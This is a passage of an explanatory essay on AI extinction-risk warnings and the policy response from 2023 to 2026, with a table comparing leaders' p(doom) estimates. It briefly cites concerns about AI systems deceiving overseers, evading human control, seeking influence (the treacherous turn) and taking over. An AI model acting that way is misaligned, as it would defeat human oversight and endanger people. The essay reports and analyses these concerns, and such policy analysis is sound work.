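The extinction statement's lack of demands probably mattered more to company heads than its brevity. In March, the signatories had asked Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to stop their main work, and any one of them who stopped alone would have given the other two an advantage. The extinction statement says that reducing the risk "should be a global priority" but not whose priority, or what anyone should give up for it. All three could sign it and keep training models without breaking their word. Signatories could also disagree completely about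 the remedy. One might want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and another might think it safest for his own company to build it first.

Neither letter gives a probability, which also made them easier to sign. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million deaths in expectation, more than the roughly 7 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had officially reported. Somebody who put the chance at 0.1% could therefore sincerely call the risk a global priority, and so could somebody who put it at 50%. A signature doesn't show how likely the signer thought extinction was.

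The statement is seriously limited as evidence. It shows that hundreds of well-informed people thought the risk large enough to deserve attention, but not how large they thought it was or whether they agreed with one another.

The missing number was also a problem for the pause letter, because its signatories were asking for a sacrifice. To decide whether a six-month delay is worth it, we would want to know roughly how likely a disaster is and how much the delay would reduce that likelihood, but the letter gave neither figure. Several signatories of the extinction statement, including Hinton, have given their own probabilities in interviews, but the other signatories never endorsed them.

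### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

Governments already spend money and sign treaties to reduce the risks of pandemics and nuclear weapons, and officials who worry about them are taken seriously. Putting AI in the same sentence suggested that it was a similarly serious concern rather than science fiction. In May 2023 most readers also remembered a recent pandemic, a danger that experts had warned about and governments had neglected. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, made this argument in the press release, saying that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19." He found the example of nuclear weapons encouraging because countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of war.

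The sentence compares the priority of the risks, not their likelihood. Two dangers can deserve the same priority even if one is much less likely, for example because the less likely one would be worse or has fewer people working on it. This distinction was lost almost at once, partly because of the Center's own press release, which was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Bove's report described threats "on par with" nuclear warfare and pandemics.

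The evidence for extinction risk from AI also differs in kind from the evidence for pandemics and nuclear war, and readers who trust the comparison may not realize this. Historians can count past pandemics, and physicists have measured what nuclear weapons do to cities. No AI has come close to killing everyone, so the case for extinction risk rests on argument and on what we can infer from weaker systems.

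Pandemics and nuclear war are also not clear examples of extinction risk. Either could kill a huge number of people, but in most accounts some people survive, as Altman had said of engineered viruses in 2015. The statement allows for this by calling them "societal-scale risks", but a quick reader could conclude that AI, pandemics and nuclear war all threaten the survival of the species.

AI also differs from pandemics and nuclear war in who controls the danger, which the statement's comparison makes easy to forget. Governments own nuclear weapons, and nobody produces pandemics for profit, but in 2023 private companies were building the most powerful AI systems, and the heads of three of them had signed the statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could each have stopped their own company's contribution to the risk, though not their rivals', whereas an epidemiologist who warns about the next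 pandemic usually can't prevent it.

### What came of the request to pause

The six months the letter had asked for ran out in late September 2023. Google had said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced an AI company of his own in July. OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked. Altman told senators at the May hearing that the company was not yet training GPT-4's successor and had no plans to start within six months. But this meant OpenAI had no such training to pause, and it did not commit to the letter's terms.

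No laboratory was likely to pause alone. The commercial race set off by ChatGPT was only a few months old, and a company that paused would have fallen behind without making the world much safer, because its competitors would have carried on. Hinton made the same argument about countries in his remark about China. The signatories had seen this difficulty, so they addressed all the laboratories at once and wanted governments to step in if the companies would not agree. No government imposed a moratorium in those six months either.

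## What did governments do with the warnings between 2023 and 2025?

Governments answered the warnings of 2023 with a summit, new institutes for testing AI models, and some reporting duties for the companies that build them. Several leaders quoted the word "extinction" in speeches, but the main texts that governments signed referred to "catastrophic" harm and loss of control. By February 2025, the United States had revoked its main order on AI, and its vice-president was telling other governments that they worried too much about safety.

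### How "extinction" became "catastrophic harm"

When the press first reported the pause letter, on 29 March 2023, the British government had already mentioned existential risk in a white paper (a statement of planned policy) on AI regulation, which it published the same day. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, welcomed the paper's inclusion of "high impact but low probability" risks, among them existential risks from artificial general intelligence. But the paper was mainly about growth. In its summary, the UK Government (2023) promised to "drive growth and prosperity" and keep Britain a leader in AI.

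Eight weeks later, on 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats," according to the joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). When the extinction statement came out six days later, Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this." In June he announced an international summit on AI safety.

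On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the whole extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023). She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts." This was the most explicit official use of the word "extinction" that year. She then asked Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, and suggested a global panel of scientists on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change. She also promised to speed up AI development by letting European start-ups train their models on the EU's supercomputers.

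President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its opening paragraph, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security. The extinction argument appears later, in a definition of large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." A model that deceives its overseers is very close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. The order's drafters could agree that the government should know about such a model without deciding whether it might kill everyone.

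The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Britain had sent the other governments a draft declaration dated 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted parts of it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, so we can compare those parts with the final text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023).

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final declaration |
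|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Where it comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The description of the harm's size barely changed, and "serious" is if anything stronger than "significant". The main change is in the last row. The draft says an AI system might try to gain influence, which is what Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear, while the final phrase could also describe a chatbot that ignores its instructions. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

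The published documents don't show who asked for the changes. But 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had to accept every word, and a government that thought talk of extinction was absurd could still agree that harm might be catastrophic. Sunak himself quoted the extinction statement in a speech a week before the summit, adding that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk now and that he did not want to be alarmist.

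In a speech in London on the summit's first day, Vice-President Kamala Harris acknowledged threats that could endanger humanity's existence, but said that other harms also felt existential to the people who suffered them. If a faulty algorithm threw an old man off his health plan, she asked, was that not existential for him? This was a fair political point, but it used "existential" in a sense unrelated to the survival of the species.

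### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that week, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. In a later policy paper, the UK Government called its institute the first government-backed organisation of its kind. Companies gave the institutes access to their models voluntarily, and neither institute could block a release.

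The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which already had an initial £100 million by the Downing Street meeting in May. Its stated purposes included advancing Britain's AI capability and improving public services as well as safety. In June, Sunak gave the job of leading it to Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called for a slower race to "God-like AI" in a newspaper essay that April. By November, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute.

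The summit also led to a regular international report on the science of AI safety, chaired by Bengio. The first full edition, published in January 2025, described loss of control as a risk on which experts disagree, so official documents still covered the subject even after politicians had stopped talking about it.

### The Senate asks for p(doom)

From September to December 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the US Senate, held nine closed-door meetings on AI called Insight Forums. He thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for the subject (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). At the first forum, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone in the room raised a hand.

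The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". According to Axios (2023), the invited participants included Malo Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. Omaar (2023) submitted a sceptical paper, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, in which she called it misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God.

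In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) recalled the pause letter and said that the aim was to discuss the risks in "concrete and sober terms", not to cause panic. He asked whether AI might help someone create a deadly new pathogen, or surpass the smartest humans. He also asked the participants to drop the usual comparisons, saying that AI was not as harmless as electricity but, in most applications, not as inherently dangerous as nuclear power or bioengineering. This is in tension with the extinction statement, which compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

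Schumer began the meeting by asking every participant for their p(doom), according to attendees' accounts in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). The question does not appear in the published opening statement. One attendee called it "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but would not give his own number.

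Schumer's question about p(doom) was striking because the term had been an in-joke on LessWrong, but it is hard to see how he could have used the answers. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability of artificial general intelligence "being disastrous for humanity", which does not specify what counts as a disaster or by when it would happen. Nobody published the figures. Schumer told reporters afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected, so he seems to have asked mainly to find out how worried they were.

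In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) called alignment research "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems" and said that the federal government should help ensure it happened. But that afternoon's forum was on national security, and afterwards he said that the United States needed to invest more in AI for defence. Fortune (2023) reported that by the end of the month he was describing a comprehensive, bipartisan AI law as "exceedingly ambitious". In May 2024, he and three other senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI outside defence. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by the end of 2025.

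### How far did the warnings cause these steps?

The warnings clearly reached political leaders, since Sunak and von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and Schumer cited the pause letter. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) links the summit directly to the statement and describes policymakers that June as "in a state of panic." But politicians can quote a warning to support something they already wanted to do.

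The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of a policy that began before the warnings. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation when she took office in 2019, and the Commission proposed the law more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The warnings may have affected the late drafting, since one of the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) in the final 2024 law repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" almost exactly.

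*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) gives his aides' account of why he acted. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by fake images of himself and his dog, and by software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden worried about scammers phoning older people in a loved one's voice, and he thought the government had acted too late on social media. Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House about present harms such as faulty facial recognition. The article comes closest to extinction risk when it describes Biden watching a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been worried before, he "saw plenty more to worry about."

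This account is probably incomplete. Aides talking to a news agency on the day of a signing will naturally prefer to talk about a scammer fooling a grandmother than about human extinction. Voice cloning also doesn't explain why the order covers models that might evade human control, so somebody involved in drafting it was thinking about the dangers that AI safety researchers had described.

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics quoted in the coverage feared that the fellows would draw attention away from AI's present harms (Fortune, 2023). The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had signed the extinction statement. A spokesman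 for the foundation replied that it was separate from Horizon, which ran the fellowship, according to The New American, a magazine hostile to the network.

The funding is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence. Showing influence would require evidence that offices with a fellow acted differently from similar offices without one, and nobody has published such a comparison. Congress passed neither a licensing system nor any other broad law on advanced AI, so the results there don't suggest a takeover. Influence on the executive order is more plausible, because a few well-placed advisers can matter a lot when officials draft a technical definition in private. The same community had developed the argument, paid for some of the advisers and signed the statement, so the network was not separate from the public warnings.

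Competition was the strongest other motive, especially in Britain. Two days after seeing the three company heads, Sunak met Google's Pichai, and the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that they discussed growth and Britain as a "science and technology superpower". The New Statesman reported that he wanted light rules to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies, and quoted him as saying "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, credited him with attempting global leadership but noted complaints about a "doom-laden focus". Extreme risk gave Sunak a subject that no other country had claimed, which he needed if Britain was to lead on AI.

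Still, ambition doesn't explain why he chose safety over, for example, a trade fair. The taskforce is the best evidence that the warnings had an effect of their own. Its funding and some of its safety work predate the extinction statement, but within six months it had changed from a body partly meant to build British AI into one for testing AI built by others. Without the warnings, there would probably still have been an AI Act, a British bid for leadership and an American order about fraud and bias, but the safety institutes seem much less likely.

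### The board crisis and the California veto

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with ties to effective altruism who had voted against him, lost their seats.

Many commentators described the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman as a failed coup by people who feared AI. The board never gave that reason, and the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, denied that it had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. But the story damaged effective altruists' reputation when reporters were already asking about their influence on governments. Altman had said in June that it was important that the board could fire him, yet when it did, it could not keep him out.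 That is a reason to want outside rules, though few politicians drew that conclusion.

California came closest to making such rules. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to developers of models costing over $100 million to train. They would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if they caused "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Unlike the extinction statement of May 2023, the bill would have made companies pay to reduce the risk, and people who had agreed on the statement disagreed about the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, as did Musk. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, with OpenAI arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

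Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the state should not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, but objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, giving the public "a false sense of security". The objection has some merit, but a law that also covered small models would have faced even more opposition from industry.

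A year later, in 2025, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An event no bigger than a bad plane crash could therefore count as catastrophic under the law, while forecasting studies commonly use a far higher threshold.

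### Washington changes course

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party's platform had promised this the previous summer, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so he was not responding to new evidence about extinction. Three days later, he issued a new order telling officials to review all policies and other actions taken under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). An order of 2026 revived some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

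In February 2025, France hosted the third summit in the series that had begun at Bletchley, and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also suggested that governments should check whether safety rules requested by large companies would benefit the public or the companies. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and gave it more work on crime and national security. In June, the United States dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name, though both institutes kept testing models.

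Officials lost interest in the warnings even though the technology had not disappointed them. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were by then predicting that machines would match people at most intellectual work within a few years. Altman had reportedly told Trump that artificial general intelligence would arrive during his presidency. The possibility that it would come soon had been a reason for caution in 2023, but by early 2025 American officials mostly saw it as a reason to build it before China did, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January. Two years had also passed since GPT-4 without any AI disaster. That was little evidence about the safety of more capable systems, but it made the warnings less urgent for politicians with other priorities.

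Altman's testimony changed too. In May 2023 he had asked senators for an agency to license the most capable models. On 8 May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", the committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, asked him how harmful it would be if America copied Europe and required companies to get government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz had invited that answer, much as Blumenthal had invited one about jobs two years earlier. Altman could say that he had only wanted licences for systems far beyond those of 2023, but a licence is a form of approval in advance, and by his own account those systems were now much closer.

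## What probabilities have technology leaders stated, and of what?

Since 2023, technology leaders and AI researchers have put the chance that AI ends in disaster at from under 0.01% to over 99%. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and the rest is because people are answering different questions. For example, one speaker means that everybody dies within ten years, while another means that civilisation goes badly wrong at some unstated time.

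### Twelve statements by ten people

The quotations from Amodei and Musk, and the higher of Hinton's two figures for 2024, come from a collection by ControlAI, a campaign group. The group has an interest in publishing alarming quotations, but it dates each one and links to the original. A dash means the item is missing from the statement as published, though the speaker may have supplied it elsewhere in the same conversation.

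| Speaker | Date | Setting | Number | Outcome meant | Time span | Condition | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | Own blog | About 50% | We have "irreversibly messed up our future" | 10 years from powerful AI | Somebody builds powerful AI | – |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | ABC News, Australia | About 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | A decade, for the first step only | – | Combines the chances of several steps |
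| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | Podcast | 10–25% | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | – | – | – |
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Report on the website TechRadar | Under 0.01% | AI wipes us out | – | – | – |
| Roman Yampolskiy | June 2024 | Lex Fridman's podcast | 99.9% | AI wipes us out | 100 years | – | Nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | Questions and answers with METR | Over 50%, or 10–20% after adjustment | "The existential threat" | – | – | – |
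| Elon Musk | March 2025 | Interview with Senator Ted Cruz | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Robots annihilate humanity | 5–10 years | – | – |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Axios event | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | – | – | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | 10 years | – | We have never made anything cleverer than ourselves |
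| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | Essay in *Time* | About 50% | "We all die" | – | Somebody builds superintelligence | Basic questions about AI safety remain open |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | NDTV World Summit, Delhi | One in three | AI kills humanity | 10 years | "It depends on what we do next" | Nobody knows how to give AI reliable priorities |
| Nate Soares | 2026 | Interview with Nicholas Thompson | Over 50% | Humans are gone | 10 years | – | A machine would treat people as obstacles |

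Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who later worked on safety at the American government's AI institute. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Irving was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

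Seven of the twelve statements are plainly about AI killing or wiping out humanity. The other five are about broader or vaguer outcomes. For example, Amodei's "really, really badly" could describe a terrible war that most people survive.

One person's estimate can change a lot depending on the outcome. Christiano put about 50% on humanity irreversibly ruining its future, but only about 20% on an AI takeover. *The Independent* ran the larger figure under the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) that he put perhaps 20% on AI killing everybody and about 70% on "some sort of catastrophe", either of which could be given as his p(doom).

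Five statements have no time span, and two more measure time from an event or cover only one step of the argument. Readers can easily mistake a statement without a deadline for one that has one. For example, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, wrote that our actions over the next two to ten years will determine whether we survive, but he did not say that we would die within ten years.

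Six of the twelve probabilities come without a reason. Most of the other six come with a reason to think there is a danger, but not a reason to think its probability is 10% rather than 3% or 40%. The exception is Bengio, who described how he got his number.

### Why the time span matters

A 10% risk within ten years is much worse than a 10% risk by 2100. One way to compare them is to assume, only for illustration, that the risk is the same every year. The real risk would presumably jump when somebody built a machine much cleverer than us, and might fall afterwards if the machine turned out to be safe.

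If we have a 90% chance of surviving ten years, our chance of surviving each year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the risk is about 1% a year. At this rate, our chance of surviving the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is 0.9 to the power of 7.4, or about 46%, and the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 54%.

Someone who says "10% by 2100" is claiming a much lower risk for the next decade than someone who says "10% within ten years." Spread evenly over 74 years, 10% is about 0.14% a year, or 1.4% over ten years. Both people could say "10%" in interviews even though their estimates for the next decade differ sevenfold.

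### Why the condition matters

Bengio told ABC News there was a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI itself, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, but his overall estimate was about 20%, so he must have allowed for something else, such as the chance that humanity would fend off the attack.

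His 20% already includes the possibility that nobody builds human-level AI within ten years. If he saw no danger in that case, all of the 20% would come from the half of futures in which such AI does arrive, and the risk in those futures would be 40%. Irving's figure of about 50% is for the case in which somebody builds superintelligence, as he specified in a later post on X. Human-level AI and superintelligence are different, but the two men's estimates are probably much closer than they look.

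Some speakers make their estimates conditional on politics. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in July 2023 that if he saw little international coordination, extinction would be "more likely than not". That estimate covers only the case of little coordination, so it isn't his overall probability of extinction.

### Hinton's two figures

Before Hinton gave a number, he said only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, in a television interview in March 2023. He added, "That's all I'll say," according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a transcript of the exchange.

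By June 2024 he had two estimates. Answering questions from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking account of the opinions of everybody he knew, he said, a plausible figure was 10 to 20%.

Hinton reaches the higher figure when he considers the arguments by himself. He reports the lower one after taking into account that capable colleagues have considered the same arguments and are less worried. This adjustment is sensible, because their disagreement may mean he has made a mistake.

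Hinton gave no formula for the adjustment, but a simple average shows how large it can be. If he said 50%, and four colleagues whose judgement he trusted as much as his own said 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%, the average would be about 17%. That is inside his public range and only about a third of his own figure.

This makes Hinton's public estimate of "10 to 20%" hard to combine with other experts' estimates. Someone who settles on a number between his and LeCun's "almost zero" would count the sceptics twice, because Hinton has already moved his number towards those of people like LeCun. To combine experts' views properly, we would need the estimate each of them held before listening to the others, and Hinton is unusual in having published his.

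The lower figure is the one that spread, and reporters attached different outcomes to it. In December 2024 the former British chancellor Sajid Javid asked Hinton on BBC radio whether he had changed his estimate, and he replied, in effect, "not really, 10 to 20%". The Greek newspaper Eleftheros Typos, in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, described this as the chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* described it as the chance of extinction within three decades. A few months later Hinton himself used the same range for the chance that AI will "take over", and TechSpot quoted him as calling it "just a wild guess".

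His reason in the radio interview was that people have never had to deal with anything more intelligent than themselves. He knew of hardly any cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. According to ZME Science, the only example he gave was a baby controlling its mother, which he said evolution had done a lot to make possible.

In September 2026 the *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he put the risk of AI killing everyone in the next ten years above 10%, a figure she took from an Anthropic researcher. He said that nobody knew how to estimate the risk but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026) shows that the number, the outcome and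 the deadline all came from the question, so Hinton was accepting someone else's estimate as reasonable, which is a weaker claim than offering his own.

His estimate of the risk per decade rose, even though his stated figure went from 10–20% to 10%, because the new figure covers one decade instead of three. At a constant rate, the earlier estimate works out to only about 3.5–7% per decade. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that in the same interview he again shortened his forecast for machines smarter than people, from 10–20 years to perhaps 10 or less, which is consistent with the increase.

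### Who changed their number?

Hendrycks's estimate changed the most. By December 2023 he put his p(doom) above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. His remark about international coordination suggests that the change was partly due to politics.

Amodei gave a probability of 10–25% in 2023 and 25% in 2025. The second figure is the top of the first range, and he worded the outcomes differently, so we can't tell whether he had become more worried or had just stopped giving a range. In January 2026 he wrote that we were "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but he didn't give a new percentage.

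Musk said in February 2025 that a good outcome was about 80% likely, with "only 20% chance of annihilation". The two figures add up to 100%, so they exclude a future in which AI does great harm but people survive. A month later he told Cruz that annihilation was "20% likely, maybe 10%". No new evidence about the risk had appeared in between, and he seems to have been giving round numbers off the cuff.

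Turner has given similar odds for two different outcomes. In an essay for *The Guardian* on 14 September 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, with no time span in that passage, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). At a summit in Delhi on 23 October, he gave one in three as the chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years. The second claim is stronger because an AI could take over without killing everyone. He also told the summit that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away (NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*), which helps explain the short time span.

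Even reports of the Delhi talk differ on what Turner's one-in-three figure covers. The table uses the version in *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, published by NDTV, which organised the event. In NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), the figure covers either extinction or "a catastrophic derailment of civilisation". According to the same article, Turner called the figure intuitive and said it did not come from a formal model.

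Soares and Yudkowsky wrote on the website for their book that nobody knows when smarter-than-human AI will arrive (If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*). But when an interviewer asked Soares in 2026 whether humans might not be around in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade". Business Today also reports that he has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years. His answer is compatible with what the website says, because he can be unsure of the date and still think it is probably soon. But it is a claim about timing that the book's argument doesn't need.

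At the extremes, speakers seem to care little about the precise figure. Yampolskiy put the probability at 99.999999% in March 2024 and gave Fridman a figure of 99.9% three months later. Both are close to certainty, but the second implies a chance of survival 100,000 times higher. LeCun's comparisons also vary. He gave the figure of under 0.01% along with a remark that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, quotes him as saying only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Many people think the probability of nuclear war is far higher than 0.01%, so the second comparison would allow a much higher number.

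### People who would not give a number

Several people leading AI development have avoided giving a percentage. In October 2025 Altman called the risk big enough to take seriously, and in early 2024 Hassabis called it worth researching very carefully. Some lists record these answers as "more than 0%", which is too vague to show how likely either man thinks the risk is.

When Fridman asked Google's Pichai about p(doom) in June 2025, Pichai said that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high" but that he was optimistic. He argued that if the danger became obvious, all of humanity would work together to prevent it. That would make the risk self-limiting, but only if people noticed the danger in time, which Bostrom's treacherous turn gives us reason to doubt. Srinivas Narayanan, then a vice president of engineering at OpenAI, said "I just don't know" when asked about the doomers' view (Axios'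 *Behind the Curtain*).

Yudkowsky also avoids giving a probability, preferring to say that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) describes him as rejecting "a polite percentage". Online lists still put him at over 95%. He and Soares do not claim complete certainty. They compare their book's title to a warning shouted at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him (If Anyone Builds It's *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*).

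Others have given ranges so wide that they amount to not answering. Jan Leike, then leading alignment work at OpenAI, said 10–90% in July 2023, which rules out little more than near-certainty in either direction.

### How the question became routine

General news outlets began explaining p(doom) in the summer of 2023. That July, ABC News in Australia published an article about the term, and the business magazine *Fast Company* offered to help readers calculate their own score. On 6 December, the same day Schumer asked for everyone's p(doom) at his Senate forum, the *New York Times* published Kevin Roose's article *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric*.

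After that, it became a standard interview question. *The Spectator* and *The New Yorker* both covered the subject in March 2024, and a podcast called *Doom Debates* now regularly asks its guests for their number. An Australian rock band named its record label p(doom). The question appeals to reporters because it is quick to ask and the answer fits in a headline. People also began collecting the answers in lists and charts, which tend to leave out qualifiers such as "within ten years" and "if we build it". One chart, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, carries a warning that conditions, time spans and definitions of doom vary between entries. It groups people by their reasoning as well as their numbers, which is more informative than numbers alone.

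These estimates also change when reporters repeat them. *Behind the Curtain* reported Amodei's chance of something going "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a 10–25% chance that AI "could destroy humanity". Irving wrote that he was "not claiming precision", but the next day the *Irish Examiner* ran the headline "50% chance we all die", without that caveat, above a story about someone else's resignation (Milmo (2026), in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*). Two reports on Soares compare him with Hinton but give Hinton's estimate differently, as 10–20% over a few decades (IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*) and as more than 10% in the next decade (Slovenske novice's *Strokovnjak za umetno inteligenco prenehal varčevati*).

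NDTV's Hindi article *चैटबॉट नहीं, ये AI हैं इंसानों के लिए खतरा* (2026) correctly explains that Turner saw a 33% chance of extinction or the ruin of civilisation, but its headline says AI could wipe out 33% of the population. That would mean about 2.7 billion deaths and more than 5 billion survivors, which Turner had not predicted.

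## Why is an unexplained probability of extinction hard to evaluate?

If someone says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone and gives no reasons, a listener has almost no way to check the figure. There are no past cases to count, and nobody has a reliable model of how a much more capable AI would behave. Waiting doesn't help much, because ten years of survival would be unsurprising whether the risk had been 1% or 20%. If the speaker explains the reasoning, others can more easily dispute the estimate, though it may be just as wrong.

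### The case against using p(doom) in policy

The fullest critique is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in AI as Normal Technology by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They write that a forecaster could try to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability by pointing to past frequencies, deriving the number from a model, or asking the sceptic to trust his judgement. They think all three methods fail for extinction by AI.

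An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash by counting past crashes among similar drivers, who form the reference class. The choice of class is partly subjective, but Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that it might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. In 2015, someone forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro could have looked at failed negotiations, countries leaving treaties, or forced changes of currency.

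People have tried to estimate the risk from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it. The estimate also depends largely on which comparison is used. Counting past technologies gives an estimate near zero, because none has killed everyone. The estimate is far higher if one counts species that have lived alongside a much cleverer one, as gorillas do with humans.

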